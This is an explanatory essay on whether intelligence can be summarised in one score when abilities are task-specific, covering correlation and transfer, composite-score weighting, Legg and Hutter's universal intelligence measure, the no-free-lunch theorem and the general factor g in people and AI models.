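# Measuring intelligence when abilities are task-specific, and whether fast learning from data shows superhuman intelligence

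## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Psychologists and AI researchers both estimate intelligence from test performance, and often report the estimate as one number, such as an IQ for a person or a place on an index for an AI model. One number summarises ability well when systems that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at the others. But some programs far outdo people on one task and fail at another. Some also take in text much faster than anyone can read, which can seem like a sign of superhuman intelligence.

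Suppose a chess program beats every human player but can do nothing else, while a person plays chess badly but could learn a new job within a few months. The program is more intelligent if we judge by strength at chess, but the person is if we judge by the range of things each can do or how readily each learns something new. A real example of such a program is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world's best player, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) points out that neither the machine nor what its builders had learned carried over to anything except similar board games.

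A model's score on a published index also depends on which tests the index includes. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks (standard sets of test items) into one score for each AI model. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own domain. If the index consisted of board games instead, the chess program would rank near the top.

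### Skill, ability and intelligence

A skill is how well a system performs one task at a given time, such as a player's current strength at chess. An ability is a lasting capacity that shows in performance on a family of similar tasks. Someone with good spatial ability will probably read maps well, pack a car boot well and do well at geometry. Psychologists call an ability a construct because they can't observe it directly and instead infer it from the pattern of scores on different tests.

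Intelligence is harder to define. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six candidate definitions for comparing people with AI: performance on IQ tests, complex problem-solving, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, efficient learning, and accurate prediction. Chen finds that none is widely accepted and proposes another, which combines prediction with the capacity to benefit from it. Chen takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap the view that such definitions are more or less satisfactory for the scientific work at hand, rather than right or wrong. That view seems sensible here too, provided that anyone making a claim about intelligence states which definition they are using.

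*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) separates the view that intelligence is breadth of performance from the view that it is a hidden property that explains the breadth. The paper traces the first view to the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who summarized some 70 definitions of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across many environments. Dhar and colleagues hold that breadth is all an evaluator needs. One objection is that a hidden property, if there were one, would support predictions about tasks that nobody has tested yet. They can answer that, in their analysis, evaluation over several tasks gives tighter guarantees about performance on further tasks than evaluation over one. But the guarantee assumes that the further tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which may not be true of a new job.

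Chollet's definition is different and more relevant to learning than the others. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills. By this definition, a chess score alone is very little evidence of intelligence, because it doesn't show how the player acquired the skill. No one is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with general abilities that could have been used to learn something else. A program's skill may instead come from knowledge its programmers wrote in, or from unlimited training data. Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores situations paired with actions and responds to each new situation with the action for the nearest stored one. With a dense enough sample of situations, it could master any video game, but it would have almost no ability to handle anything outside that sample.

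Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar point in an interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025). One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Asked which would have the better career, Patel picked the second student. Sutskever agreed and added that current AI models resemble the first student, only more so. The analogy shows why equal scores can support different conclusions about ability, though it doesn't measure anything.

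A test score can stand in for an ability only if the test is reliable and valid. A reliable test gives about the same result when someone repeats it. A valid test measures what its makers claim it measures, which psychologists check partly by seeing what else the score predicts. Human testing also assumes that people have not practised on the test items, but this assumption often fails for software. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021 and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that its training data contained the earlier problems. Its high score accurately reflected its skill on those problems but was a poor guide to its programming ability.

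### Correlation

A correlation expresses how far two sets of scores rise and fall together across a group of test-takers. The usual coefficient, r, compares each system's distance from the average on test x with its distance from the average on test y:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two averages, and Σ means a sum over all the systems. If systems above average on x are also above average on y, the products in the numerator are mostly positive and r approaches 1. If high scores on x go with low scores on y, r approaches −1. When r is near 0, a straight-line relationship gives little help in predicting one score from the other.

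The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the announcement of the company's current flagship model. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a coding test, and FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems.

| System | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | 87.8% |
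| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 83.0% |

For these figures r is about 0.32, a weak positive correlation. Most of the weakness is due to Claude Opus 5, which is third at coding and last at mathematics. Without it, r rises to about 0.81. Five systems are far too few to settle how coding and mathematics are related. All five are also recent and strong, so their scores have less room to vary, which tends to lower a correlation. Epoch AI compared a larger set of models on 17 benchmarks, using the models' ranks instead of their raw scores, and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

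### Two meanings of "uncorrelated abilities"

Calling two abilities uncorrelated can mean that, across many people or many models, being good at A does not predict being good at B. It can also mean that getting better at A does not make a single learner better at B. In the second case there is no transfer, the term researchers use for improvement on one task caused by learning another. The two claims are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other.

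Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled the available studies and found that chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on overall cognitive ability, and that stronger players score higher than weaker ones. Yet teaching children chess does not reliably improve anything else. Chess courses seemed to raise cognitive and academic scores by 0.34 standard deviations overall, but only one study gave the comparison group another new activity to control for novelty and raised expectations, and the gain in that study was 0.10. There is more evidence on music lessons, which showed a gain of 0.25 against children who did nothing special and 0.03 against children who did something else. Sala and Gobet conclude that able people are more likely to take up such pursuits and to excel at them, which produces the correlation between skill and cognitive ability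 without any transfer.

AI developers can produce a correlation between models' scores on two tasks, A and B, even without transfer between the tasks. Suppose that a unit of training on A adds one point to a model's score on A and nothing to its score on B, and likewise for B. Three developers use two, four and six units of training, each divided equally between the tasks. Their models score 1, 2 and 3 respectively on both tasks, so the scores on A and B are perfectly correlated.

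A small change to the example produces the reverse case. Each unit now adds one point to the trained skill and half a point to the other, so transfer is substantial in both directions. Three developers have ten units each. One spends everything on A, one divides the budget equally, and one spends everything on B. Their scores on A and B are 10 and 5, 7.5 and 7.5, and 5 and 10, so r is −1. Anyone who looked only at the scores would conclude that training either skill harms the other.

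Epoch AI frames the same problem in terms of two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want models that can handle many tasks.

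Telling them apart requires training one model on one subject and comparing its scores on other subjects before and after. Several groups have done this with reinforcement learning, with mixed results. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and a training program strengthens whatever led to answers that a grader marked as correct.

- In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models whose developers had trained them on code alone gained 9.49% on code and 15.44% on mathematics, and mathematics training helped with code as well. Training on mathematics, code or both did nothing for knowledge-heavy subjects, where the average change was −0.27%. In the other direction, training on knowledge-heavy questions did raise mathematics scores.
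- *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that one small model gained about 20 percentage points on a mathematics test whichever of four subjects it trained on, while its logic and puzzle scores responded mainly to training on logic and puzzles.
- According to *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse.

The last finding conflicts with *Breaking Barriers*, and the choice of starting model may be part of the reason. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two models, one from the Qwen3 family and one from the Gemma-3 family, whose performance on many other subjects moved in opposite directions after identical mathematics training. If this holds generally, asking whether mathematics transfers to coding makes little sense without naming the model and the training data. Unlike correlation, which is the same in both directions,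 transfer from A to B can differ from transfer from B to A, as the knowledge-heavy questions show.

Separating the two meanings makes some disagreements smaller. The Yale Review essay claims that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. This claim and Epoch's median of 0.73 seem to conflict, but both can be correct because the essay is mostly about a single model that solves one problem and then fails on a close variant, while Epoch looks at how models rank against each other.

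### How AI models take in information

Human learning ranges from memorising a phone number to mastering a trade. When applied to the large language models behind today's chatbots, "learning" refers to at least four processes, which differ in speed and lasting effect.

**Training** comes first. The model is a very large network of numerical weights. Given a stretch of text with the last word missing, it outputs a probability for each possible missing word. A separate program then adjusts the weights to make the actual word more probable. Repeating this over a vast body of web pages, books and transcripts is slow and expensive, but whatever the model learns stays in its weights.

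**Further training** adjusts the same weights using narrower material, such as sample conversations, human judgements about which of several answers is best, and the graded problems described above. Sutskever told Patel he had heard that all the companies have teams that produce new training environments and add them to the training. He suspects that these teams take inspiration, perhaps inadvertently, from the tests they want a new model to look good on.

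The **context window** holds the text a model can process at one time, including the user's question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. The model can use this text immediately, without any change to its weights. Context windows can now hold very long texts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding particular items in texts of between 512,000 and one million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

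**Outside look-up** means bringing in material that isn't in the model's weights or already in its context window, such as by searching the web. It has begun to overlap with memory. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for details the notes left out.

The claim that a system learns fast from data is incomplete unless the process is specified. A chatbot can answer questions about a long contract a minute after receiving it, but it will begin the next conversation with no trace of the contract unless other software has saved the text. Whether it has assimilated the contract depends on how much "assimilate" means beyond having access to information, such as keeping the information and connecting it with what the system already has.

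The first question is what a single score can mean for a system whose skills were trained separately, improved at different rates and may not help one another much. The second is whether a system that takes in information much faster than people do must therefore be more intelligent than they are in every area, or whether it could learn that fast and still lack abilities that most people have.

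## What a single intelligence score can and cannot say

A tester can average the scores on any set of tests, even unrelated ones. How well the average predicts each ability depends on how strongly the abilities correlate and how many there are.

### How well a composite score predicts each ability

Suppose many systems take tests of k abilities. The tester standardises the scores on each test by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Each ability then has a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 1, and the covariance of two abilities (the average product of their standardised scores) equals their correlation. A system's composite score is the sum of its k standardised scores. If r is the average correlation between pairs of abilities, the composite's correlation with each ability follows in three steps.

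1. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) covariances that average r, so the composite's variance is k[1 + (k − 1)r].
2. The covariance of one ability with the composite is 1 for the ability itself plus r for each of the other k − 1 abilities, which makes 1 + (k − 1)r.
3. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which here are 1 and √(k[1 + (k − 1)r]).

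Dividing and simplifying gives:

correlation of the composite with each ability = √([1 + (k − 1)r] / k)

If some pairs of abilities correlate more strongly than others, some abilities will also correlate more strongly with the composite than others do. The formula gives the average correlation with the composite across all k abilities. The table applies the formula to ten abilities. Its third column assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and a coin toss would give 50% in that column.

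| Average correlation between abilities | Correlation of the composite with each ability | Chance that the system with the higher composite is also better at a given ability | Correlation of the composite with an eleventh ability that nobody tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 71% | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 86% | 0.88 |

When r is 0.8, the composite comes close to summarizing all ten abilities. Its correlation with a typical ability is 0.91, so it accounts for 82% of the variation in that ability. A system whose composite is two standard deviations above average will almost certainly be above average at each of the ten.

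When r is 0.3, the composite accounts for 37% of the variation, and the same high-scoring system has a 94% chance of being above average at any given ability. An employer could use such a score to draw up a shortlist but would still want to test the ability the job depends on.

When r is 0, the composite accounts for only 10% of the variation in each ability, and only because each ability makes up a tenth of the total. The high-scoring system has about a one in four chance of being below average at any given ability, which means two or three weak abilities out of ten. The composite reveals even less as more abilities are tested. With a hundred uncorrelated abilities, its correlation with each of them falls to 0.10, or 1% of the variation.

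The last column matters most for claims about general intelligence, because those claims cover tasks that nobody has tested yet. Its values are given by r√(k / [1 + (k − 1)r]), which assumes that the new ability correlates with the old ones as strongly as they correlate with each other. At r = 0, the composite carries no information about the eleventh ability, however many others have been measured. Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks would put its index near the bottom row, but only for the kinds of model and task that Epoch sampled.

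A composite of uncorrelated abilities can still be meaningful if there is a basis for weighting them. A price index measures what a household's usual shopping costs, even if the prices of bread and petrol move independently, because the weights come from the household's own spending. Similarly, an employer who knows how much of a job is writing and how much is arithmetic can weight two test scores accordingly, and the total will be a fair estimate of performance in that job. Intelligence in general has no comparable mix of tasks from which to derive the weights.

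### When the weights decide the order

An example with two systems, each scored from 0 to 100 on three abilities, shows the problem. System A is good with people and System B is good at science.

| | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Composite with equal weights | Composite with half the weight on social ability and a quarter on each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 50 | 40 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
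| System B | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60.0 | 57.5 |

B is ahead of A when all abilities have equal weight, but A is ahead when social ability counts for half the score. Someone could defend that weighting by arguing that most work involves other people. Only the weights differ between the two rankings, and more data would not settle which ranking is right, because the scores on each ability are already exact.

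Equal weights are not neutral, because their effect depends on how the tester has divided up the abilities. If a test battery has separate sections for algebra, geometry and conversation, equal weighting gives mathematics two thirds of the total. The tester is still choosing weights when standardising the scores, because this counts one standard deviation on any test the same as one on any other, and the size of a standard deviation depends on who took the test.

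A single score also depends on how we combine the separate scores. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes imaginary minds with social, spatial and scientific intelligence. It multiplies the three scores to get a mind's overall power, because a mind very weak in one respect might lose to a more balanced one. One mind scores 10 on everything, and another scores 100, 5 and 5. Adding the scores puts the specialist ahead by 110 to 30, and multiplying them puts it ahead by 2,500 to 1,000. But if a mind's weakest ability determines its overall power, the balanced mind is ahead by 10 to 5.

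### Being better at everything

If system A is better than system B at every ability on a list, A *dominates* B, and their ranking doesn't depend on how the abilities are weighted. Any weighted average with positive weights puts A ahead, because every term in A's total is larger than the matching term in B's. But if B is better at even one ability, a tester can put B ahead by giving that ability nearly all the weight.

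If abilities are uncorrelated, one system very rarely dominates another by beating it at every ability. Suppose two systems, A and B, are picked at random and compared on ten abilities. A has a one-in-two chance of winning each, so its chance of winning all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. B is equally likely to win all ten, so one system dominates the other in 1 of 512 pairs. If scores follow a bell curve, the share of pairs with a dominant system rises to about 7% at an average correlation of 0.3 and about 46% at 0.8. So even when a composite is an excellent summary, roughly half of all pairs have no overall winner that everyone must accept.

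These figures describe pairs drawn from the same group. A system from a much stronger group could dominate most members of a weaker one even if abilities were uncorrelated within each group. For example, a ten-year-old is better than a typical two-year-old at nearly any cognitive task, and would be even if abilities were uncorrelated among children of the same age. So a system could be better than people at everything even if abilities are uncorrelated, but its score on a few tests would be poor evidence of that.

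Dominance still requires a list of tasks, and it is harder to achieve on a longer list. One person may be better than another at mathematics, but we would still expect the weaker one to do better on at least one problem.

### An attempt to let mathematics choose the weights

The best-known attempt to avoid choosing a list and weights by hand comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who turned their definition of intelligence as achieving goals across many environments into a formula:

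Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game of chess, a number puzzle or a simulated office.
- **E** is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could in principle generate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
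- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular idealised computer, called the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves it.

The result, Υ, is a single number between 0 and 1. The environments could not be weighted equally because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but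 a test would mark that answer wrong.

The chess program Deep Blue scores low under the formula. It does extremely well at chess, but the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe, so that environment has little weight. In nearly all others, Deep Blue achieves next to nothing. Legg and Hutter conclude that it ranks below a very crude learner that records which actions have led to reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. They also accept that a gigantic look-up table would count as highly intelligent if it acted well in enough environments, which is hard to reconcile with Chollet's definition.

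No program can compute K exactly in every case, so nobody can calculate Υ. Building a usable test from the definition is also not straightforward, as Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). In the C-Test, a related but narrower test by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, people or programs complete letter sequences such as a, d, g, j. The test replaces K with a measure of complexity that can be computed. It has given plausible results with people, according to Legg and Hutter, but it doesn't cover tasks in which the test-taker's actions change what happens next.

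The other difficulty is that a high value of Υ might have little to do with what people usually mean by intelligence. An environment whose shortest program is 20 bits long has about a thousandth of the weight of one whose shortest program is 10 bits long. Any environment resembling a hospital or a law firm would need a vastly longer program, so it would count for almost nothing. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well a person would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. A program might therefore have a higher Υ than any human being and be unable to do any human job. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

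### The choice of reference machine

The weights also depend on the reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another that lacks the right commands. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. But because the weights are powers of two, a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the machine could alter the ranking of agents, though they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

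Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They prove that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the top of the scale. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, has the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but its score on a different one can be arbitrarily close to zero.

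A simple version of the construction uses an environment in which only the first move matters. Agents that go left first get the maximum reward forever, and all others get nothing. Leike and Hutter show that the rules for assigning weights allow this environment to have 99.9% of the total weight, with all other environments sharing the remaining 0.1%. Every agent that goes left first then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, regardless of how well they do in the other environments.

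Nobody would choose such weights in good faith, and Leike and Hutter call the machines in their main examples unnatural. But there is no accepted definition of a natural machine, so we can't simply allow only those. They report that Markus Müller tried to find a privileged set of machines based on how easily each can imitate the others, but failed because the calculation has no stable answer. Another proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate some standard machine with a short program, and vice versa. This limits how far anyone can distort the weights, but someone still has to choose the standard machine.

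So the result shows that the mathematics alone doesn't determine the weights. It doesn't show that every ranking by Υ is worthless, because two sensible machines might still agree about most pairs of agents, as Legg and Hutter expected.

Comparing agents by dominance doesn't help if the list includes every computable environment. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other on that list, even in the weaker sense of doing at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. If two agents behave differently, then at some point, after an identical history, one goes left and the other goes right. One environment reproduces that history and then rewards only the agent that goes left, and another rewards only the agent that goes right. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a more familiar example. AIXI would drive far worse than Google's self-driving system, which starts with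 a lot of knowledge about roads, but Google's system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Dominance is useful only for a restricted list, such as the cognitive tasks that people do.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Some critics argue that no system can be generally intelligent. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. In the version for yes-or-no questions, every learning method has an accuracy of 50% on examples it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible problems.

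Suppose a learner has seen the answers yes, yes, yes and must predict the fourth. Two possible sequences begin this way, one ending in yes and one in no. If all sequences are equally likely, the first three answers give no information about the fourth, and every method of guessing is right half the time. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states that, in general, any learner choosing among n possible answers will be wrong a fraction (n − 1)/n of the time. With ten possible answers, any learner would be wrong 90% of the time, the same as a random guesser.

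The theorem does imply that calling one learner better than another overall requires an assumption about which problems are likely, just as a composite score requires weights. A related theorem shows that every learner does badly on some task on which another does well, so no learner can be best at every conceivable task.

But the theorem does not cover averages over the problems that people and machines actually meet. It assumes that all problems are equally likely, which amounts to assuming that the world is almost entirely random. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise by measuring how far a computer can compress the data. Fewer than one in half a million strings of a given length can be compressed by at least 20 bits. Real data sets usually compress far more because they contain regularities, and a learner that looks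 for simple regularities can exploit them in many fields.

Researchers tested whether one learning method could work for many subjects by rearranging tables of data, on topics such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, as if they were images, and training image-recognition networks on them. The networks learned patterns that provably carried over to new cases, even though the tables had no spatial structure. This would be surprising if each problem needed its own specialised learner, so it supports the possibility of one learning method for many subjects. It doesn't show that one trained system will be good at all of them, because each network still had to learn from its own table.

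Legg and Hutter similarly reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't treat all environments as equally likely. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* adds that a system needs to do well only in most environments that matter. The same post also says that generalists might turn out to be much worse than specialists for some other reason. The theorem doesn't settle this, so it would take experiments to find out.

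### The argument against linear models

If neither the tests nor the mathematics supplies the weights, one might conclude that there is no overall level of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) draw roughly this conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue against what they call the linear model, which places all intelligent beings, at least approximately, on one scale from less to more intelligent. People who describe AI as climbing from "narrow" to "human-level" to "superintelligent" usually assume something like this model.

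They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The more kinds of goals and environments a system can handle, the more general its intelligence. Because there are vast numbers of both, intelligence has a vast number of dimensions. They argue in three main steps that these dimensions do not reduce to one.

1. There is no correct way to divide goals and environments into types or to weight the types. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer.
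2. This might not matter if there were one underlying capacity for the models to measure. But they doubt that there is. Seeing where objects are in a cluttered room takes sophisticated processing, and they see no reason to think it forms a single capacity with solving verbal puzzles.
3. If the dimensions correlate only weakly, then squeezing them into one number throws away a great deal of information.

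They add that using people as the standard makes the choice of tasks parochial. Humans cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, so we would score as unintelligent on a test built around those tasks. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, which they say affects how it should be tested.

The third step is right, and the composite formula shows how much information is lost. The first step is too strong as stated, because how much two models' rankings can differ also depends on how correlated the abilities are. Suppose Model X averages five abilities, Model Y averages five others, and each pair of abilities has correlation r. Whatever the distribution of scores, the correlation between the two composites is r / (r + (1 − r)/5). If r is 0, the composites are uncorrelated, and the models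 will put two systems in opposite orders about as often as in the same order. If r is 0.3, the correlation between the composites is 0.68. If r is 0.8, it is 0.95, so the models would rank most systems in nearly the same order even though they share no abilities. Whether it is easy to find a Model Y with very different results is therefore partly an empirical question about the systems being compared.

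The charge of parochialism also has less force when the claim is about people. Calling a program superhuman compares it with humans, so it is reasonable to base the comparison on tasks that humans do and care about, as long as that choice is explicit. It would be a mistake to treat the result as a measure of intelligence for dolphins and octopuses as well.

### Is "smarter than humans" meaningless?

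Kevin Kelly goes further than Chilson and Schwitzgebel. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017), a WIRED essay, he writes that because intelligence is not a single dimension, "'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept." He compares the ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution with humans at the top, which biologists have given up because every living species has been evolving for equally long. He also says there is no scientific evidence for ranking animals as different as parrots, octopuses and gorillas by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways.

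The premise may well be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. When a quality has many dimensions, some pairs have no definite order, but others still can. Size, for example, includes height, weight and volume. We can't say whether a tall thin person is bigger than a short heavy one without saying which we mean, but a lorry is plainly bigger than both. A few weeks before Kelly's essay appeared, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) parodied arguments of this general kind in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, with a mock proof that machines can never be larger than humans.

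Kelly's essay contains a second claim that only makes sense if the first is false. He predicts that AI systems will exceed us in many dimensions "but no one entity will do all we do better." This is a claim about dominance, and it is meaningful. He supports it by observing that after 200 years of industry no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. He also cites an engineering maxim that nothing can be the best at everything because every design involves trade-offs. These are reasons to doubt that a dominant system will be built soon, but they are not decisive. A design that trade-offs keep from being the best possible in every respect could still be better than a human in every respect, unless humans are already close to the limit of what is possible. Kelly asks why we couldn't be at the maximum, but he gives no evidence that we are.

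A more defensible version of his claim is that "smarter than humans" is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks and how much each one counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument supports this version, and it leaves room for definite answers in some cases.

### Generality in degrees

The breadth of two systems can sometimes be compared without deciding how much each task counts. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is, and that generality comes in degrees. AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, used more general methods than Deep Blue. A variant of those methods broke records at chess, and the same approach did well at Atari video games. Neither system could have gone to a shop to buy milk. But in games, the later methods could do more or less everything Deep Blue could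 and much else, so they were broader regardless of how much each game counts.

The page also relates generality to learning. Alice, who is new in town, memorises the way to the hardware store, the supermarket and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her three routes, and would score higher on a test of only those, but Beth can find her way to places she has never been. According to the page, no one has a formal theory of generality or a way of counting environments that would make it measurable. This gap matters less for lopsided comparisons, such as those involving Deep Blue and its successors, than for close ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise grant that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard.

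Such comparisons don't require strict dominance. Deep Blue beats almost everyone at chess, so a person doesn't dominate it, but only an unusual weighting of abilities would put it ahead. Suppose a person is 2 standard deviations better than a chess program at each of nine abilities, and the program is 5 standard deviations better at chess. The program has the higher composite only if chess gets more than 2/(2 + 5) of the weight, or about 29%. Few people would give chess that much weight on a list of ten abilities, so the person scores higher under any sensible weighting.

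The same sum shows where this defence fails. A machine's lead at one task can be far larger than any difference between two people. If the program were better at chess by 50 standard deviations instead of 5, chess would need less than 4% of the total weight to put the program ahead, so equal weights would do so despite its nine weaknesses. A tester could prevent this by capping the credit for any single ability, or by making a serious weakness pull the whole score down. Either rule would restore the expected answer for the chess program. But for a system that is far above people at six abilities and somewhat below them at four, the answer would depend on which rule the tester picked.

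## Whether abilities are correlated in people and in AI models

For more than a century, psychologists have studied how people's abilities correlate, and researchers now apply the same methods to AI models. In both people and models, scores on different ability tests nearly always correlate positively. The correlations are usually stronger among models, but the way developers build and test models would produce some correlation even without a general ability.

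### Principal components and factor analysis

Ten tests give 45 pairwise correlations, too many to take in at a glance. Principal component analysis summarizes the test scores in a few weighted sums that capture most of the differences between test-takers. It has five steps.

1. Standardise the scores on each of the k tests, so that each test has a variance of 1 and the total variance is k.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
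3. Find the weighted sum of scores that varies most between test-takers, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is the first component.
4. Find the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first component. This is the second component. Continue in the same way for the rest.
5. Divide each component's variance by k to get its share of the total.

If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the first component weights all the tests equally. Its share of the variance is [1 + (k − 1)r] / k, the square of the composite formula given earlier. Ten tests that correlate at 0.5 have a first component with 55% of the variance. Ten uncorrelated tests still give 10%, and five give 20%, so a share is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests.

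Small samples raise the share further, since a few test-takers will often do well on the same two tests by chance. Researchers allow for this with parallel analysis. They shuffle each test's scores among the test-takers, which removes any real correlation, and repeat the calculation thousands of times. A component counts as real only if it is larger than, say, 95% of the components of the same rank in the shuffled data.

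In factor analysis, researchers assume that each score combines a part that comes from hidden factors shared by several tests and a part that is specific to the test, including measurement error. When there is only one factor, the correlation between a test and the factor is the test's loading, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Ten tests that all correlate with each other at 0.5 could each have a loading of √0.5, or about 0.71. The factor would then account for 50% of the variance, compared with 55% for the first principal component.

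The difference arises because component analysis mixes variation specific to each test with the variation the tests share. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this matters for AI benchmarks because the phrasing of the instructions alone can change a model's score. Adding narrower factors alongside the general one also changes the general factor's share. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

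### The pattern in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and they call the general factor that summarises it g. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance.

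The pattern holds in many cultures, and researchers have reported similar patterns in dogs, orangutans and mice. It also doesn't depend much on which tests psychologists choose. When they gave the same people different test batteries, the general factors from the batteries correlated at above 0.95. The agreement would be much weaker if human abilities were unrelated, because the results would then depend heavily on how each ability was weighted.

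A general factor of this size still leaves much of the variation unexplained. For ten tests with an average correlation of 0.47, the composite formula gives a correlation of about 0.72 between a person's total and each ability. If scores follow a bell curve, then of two people, the one with the higher total has about a 76% chance of being better at any given ability. Psychologists attribute part of the remaining variation to broad abilities, such as solving unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge and short-term memory, and to narrower abilities within those.

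### Four explanations for the human pattern

Spearman thought that a single cause, a kind of mental energy, affects performance on every test. Later psychologists suggested that the cause was the speed or efficiency of the brain. If half the variation on each test comes from such a cause and half from something specific to that test, any two tests will correlate at 0.5.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations could arise without a single common cause. Suppose the mind has 100 small processes whose strengths are unrelated, and each test uses 50 of them. If any two tests share 25 processes, their covariance is 25 and each has a variance of 50, so they correlate at 25/50, or 0.5. No process affects all the tests, but the correlations match those that Spearman's single cause would produce.

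Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in 2006. Abilities may start out unrelated and then help one another grow. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary may understand more of a mathematics lesson, and a child who reasons well may work out more new words from context. Suppose ten abilities have independent starting points, and each gains m points for every point in each of the other nine. If m is about 0.075, the correlation between any two abilities is 0.5 once growth levels off.

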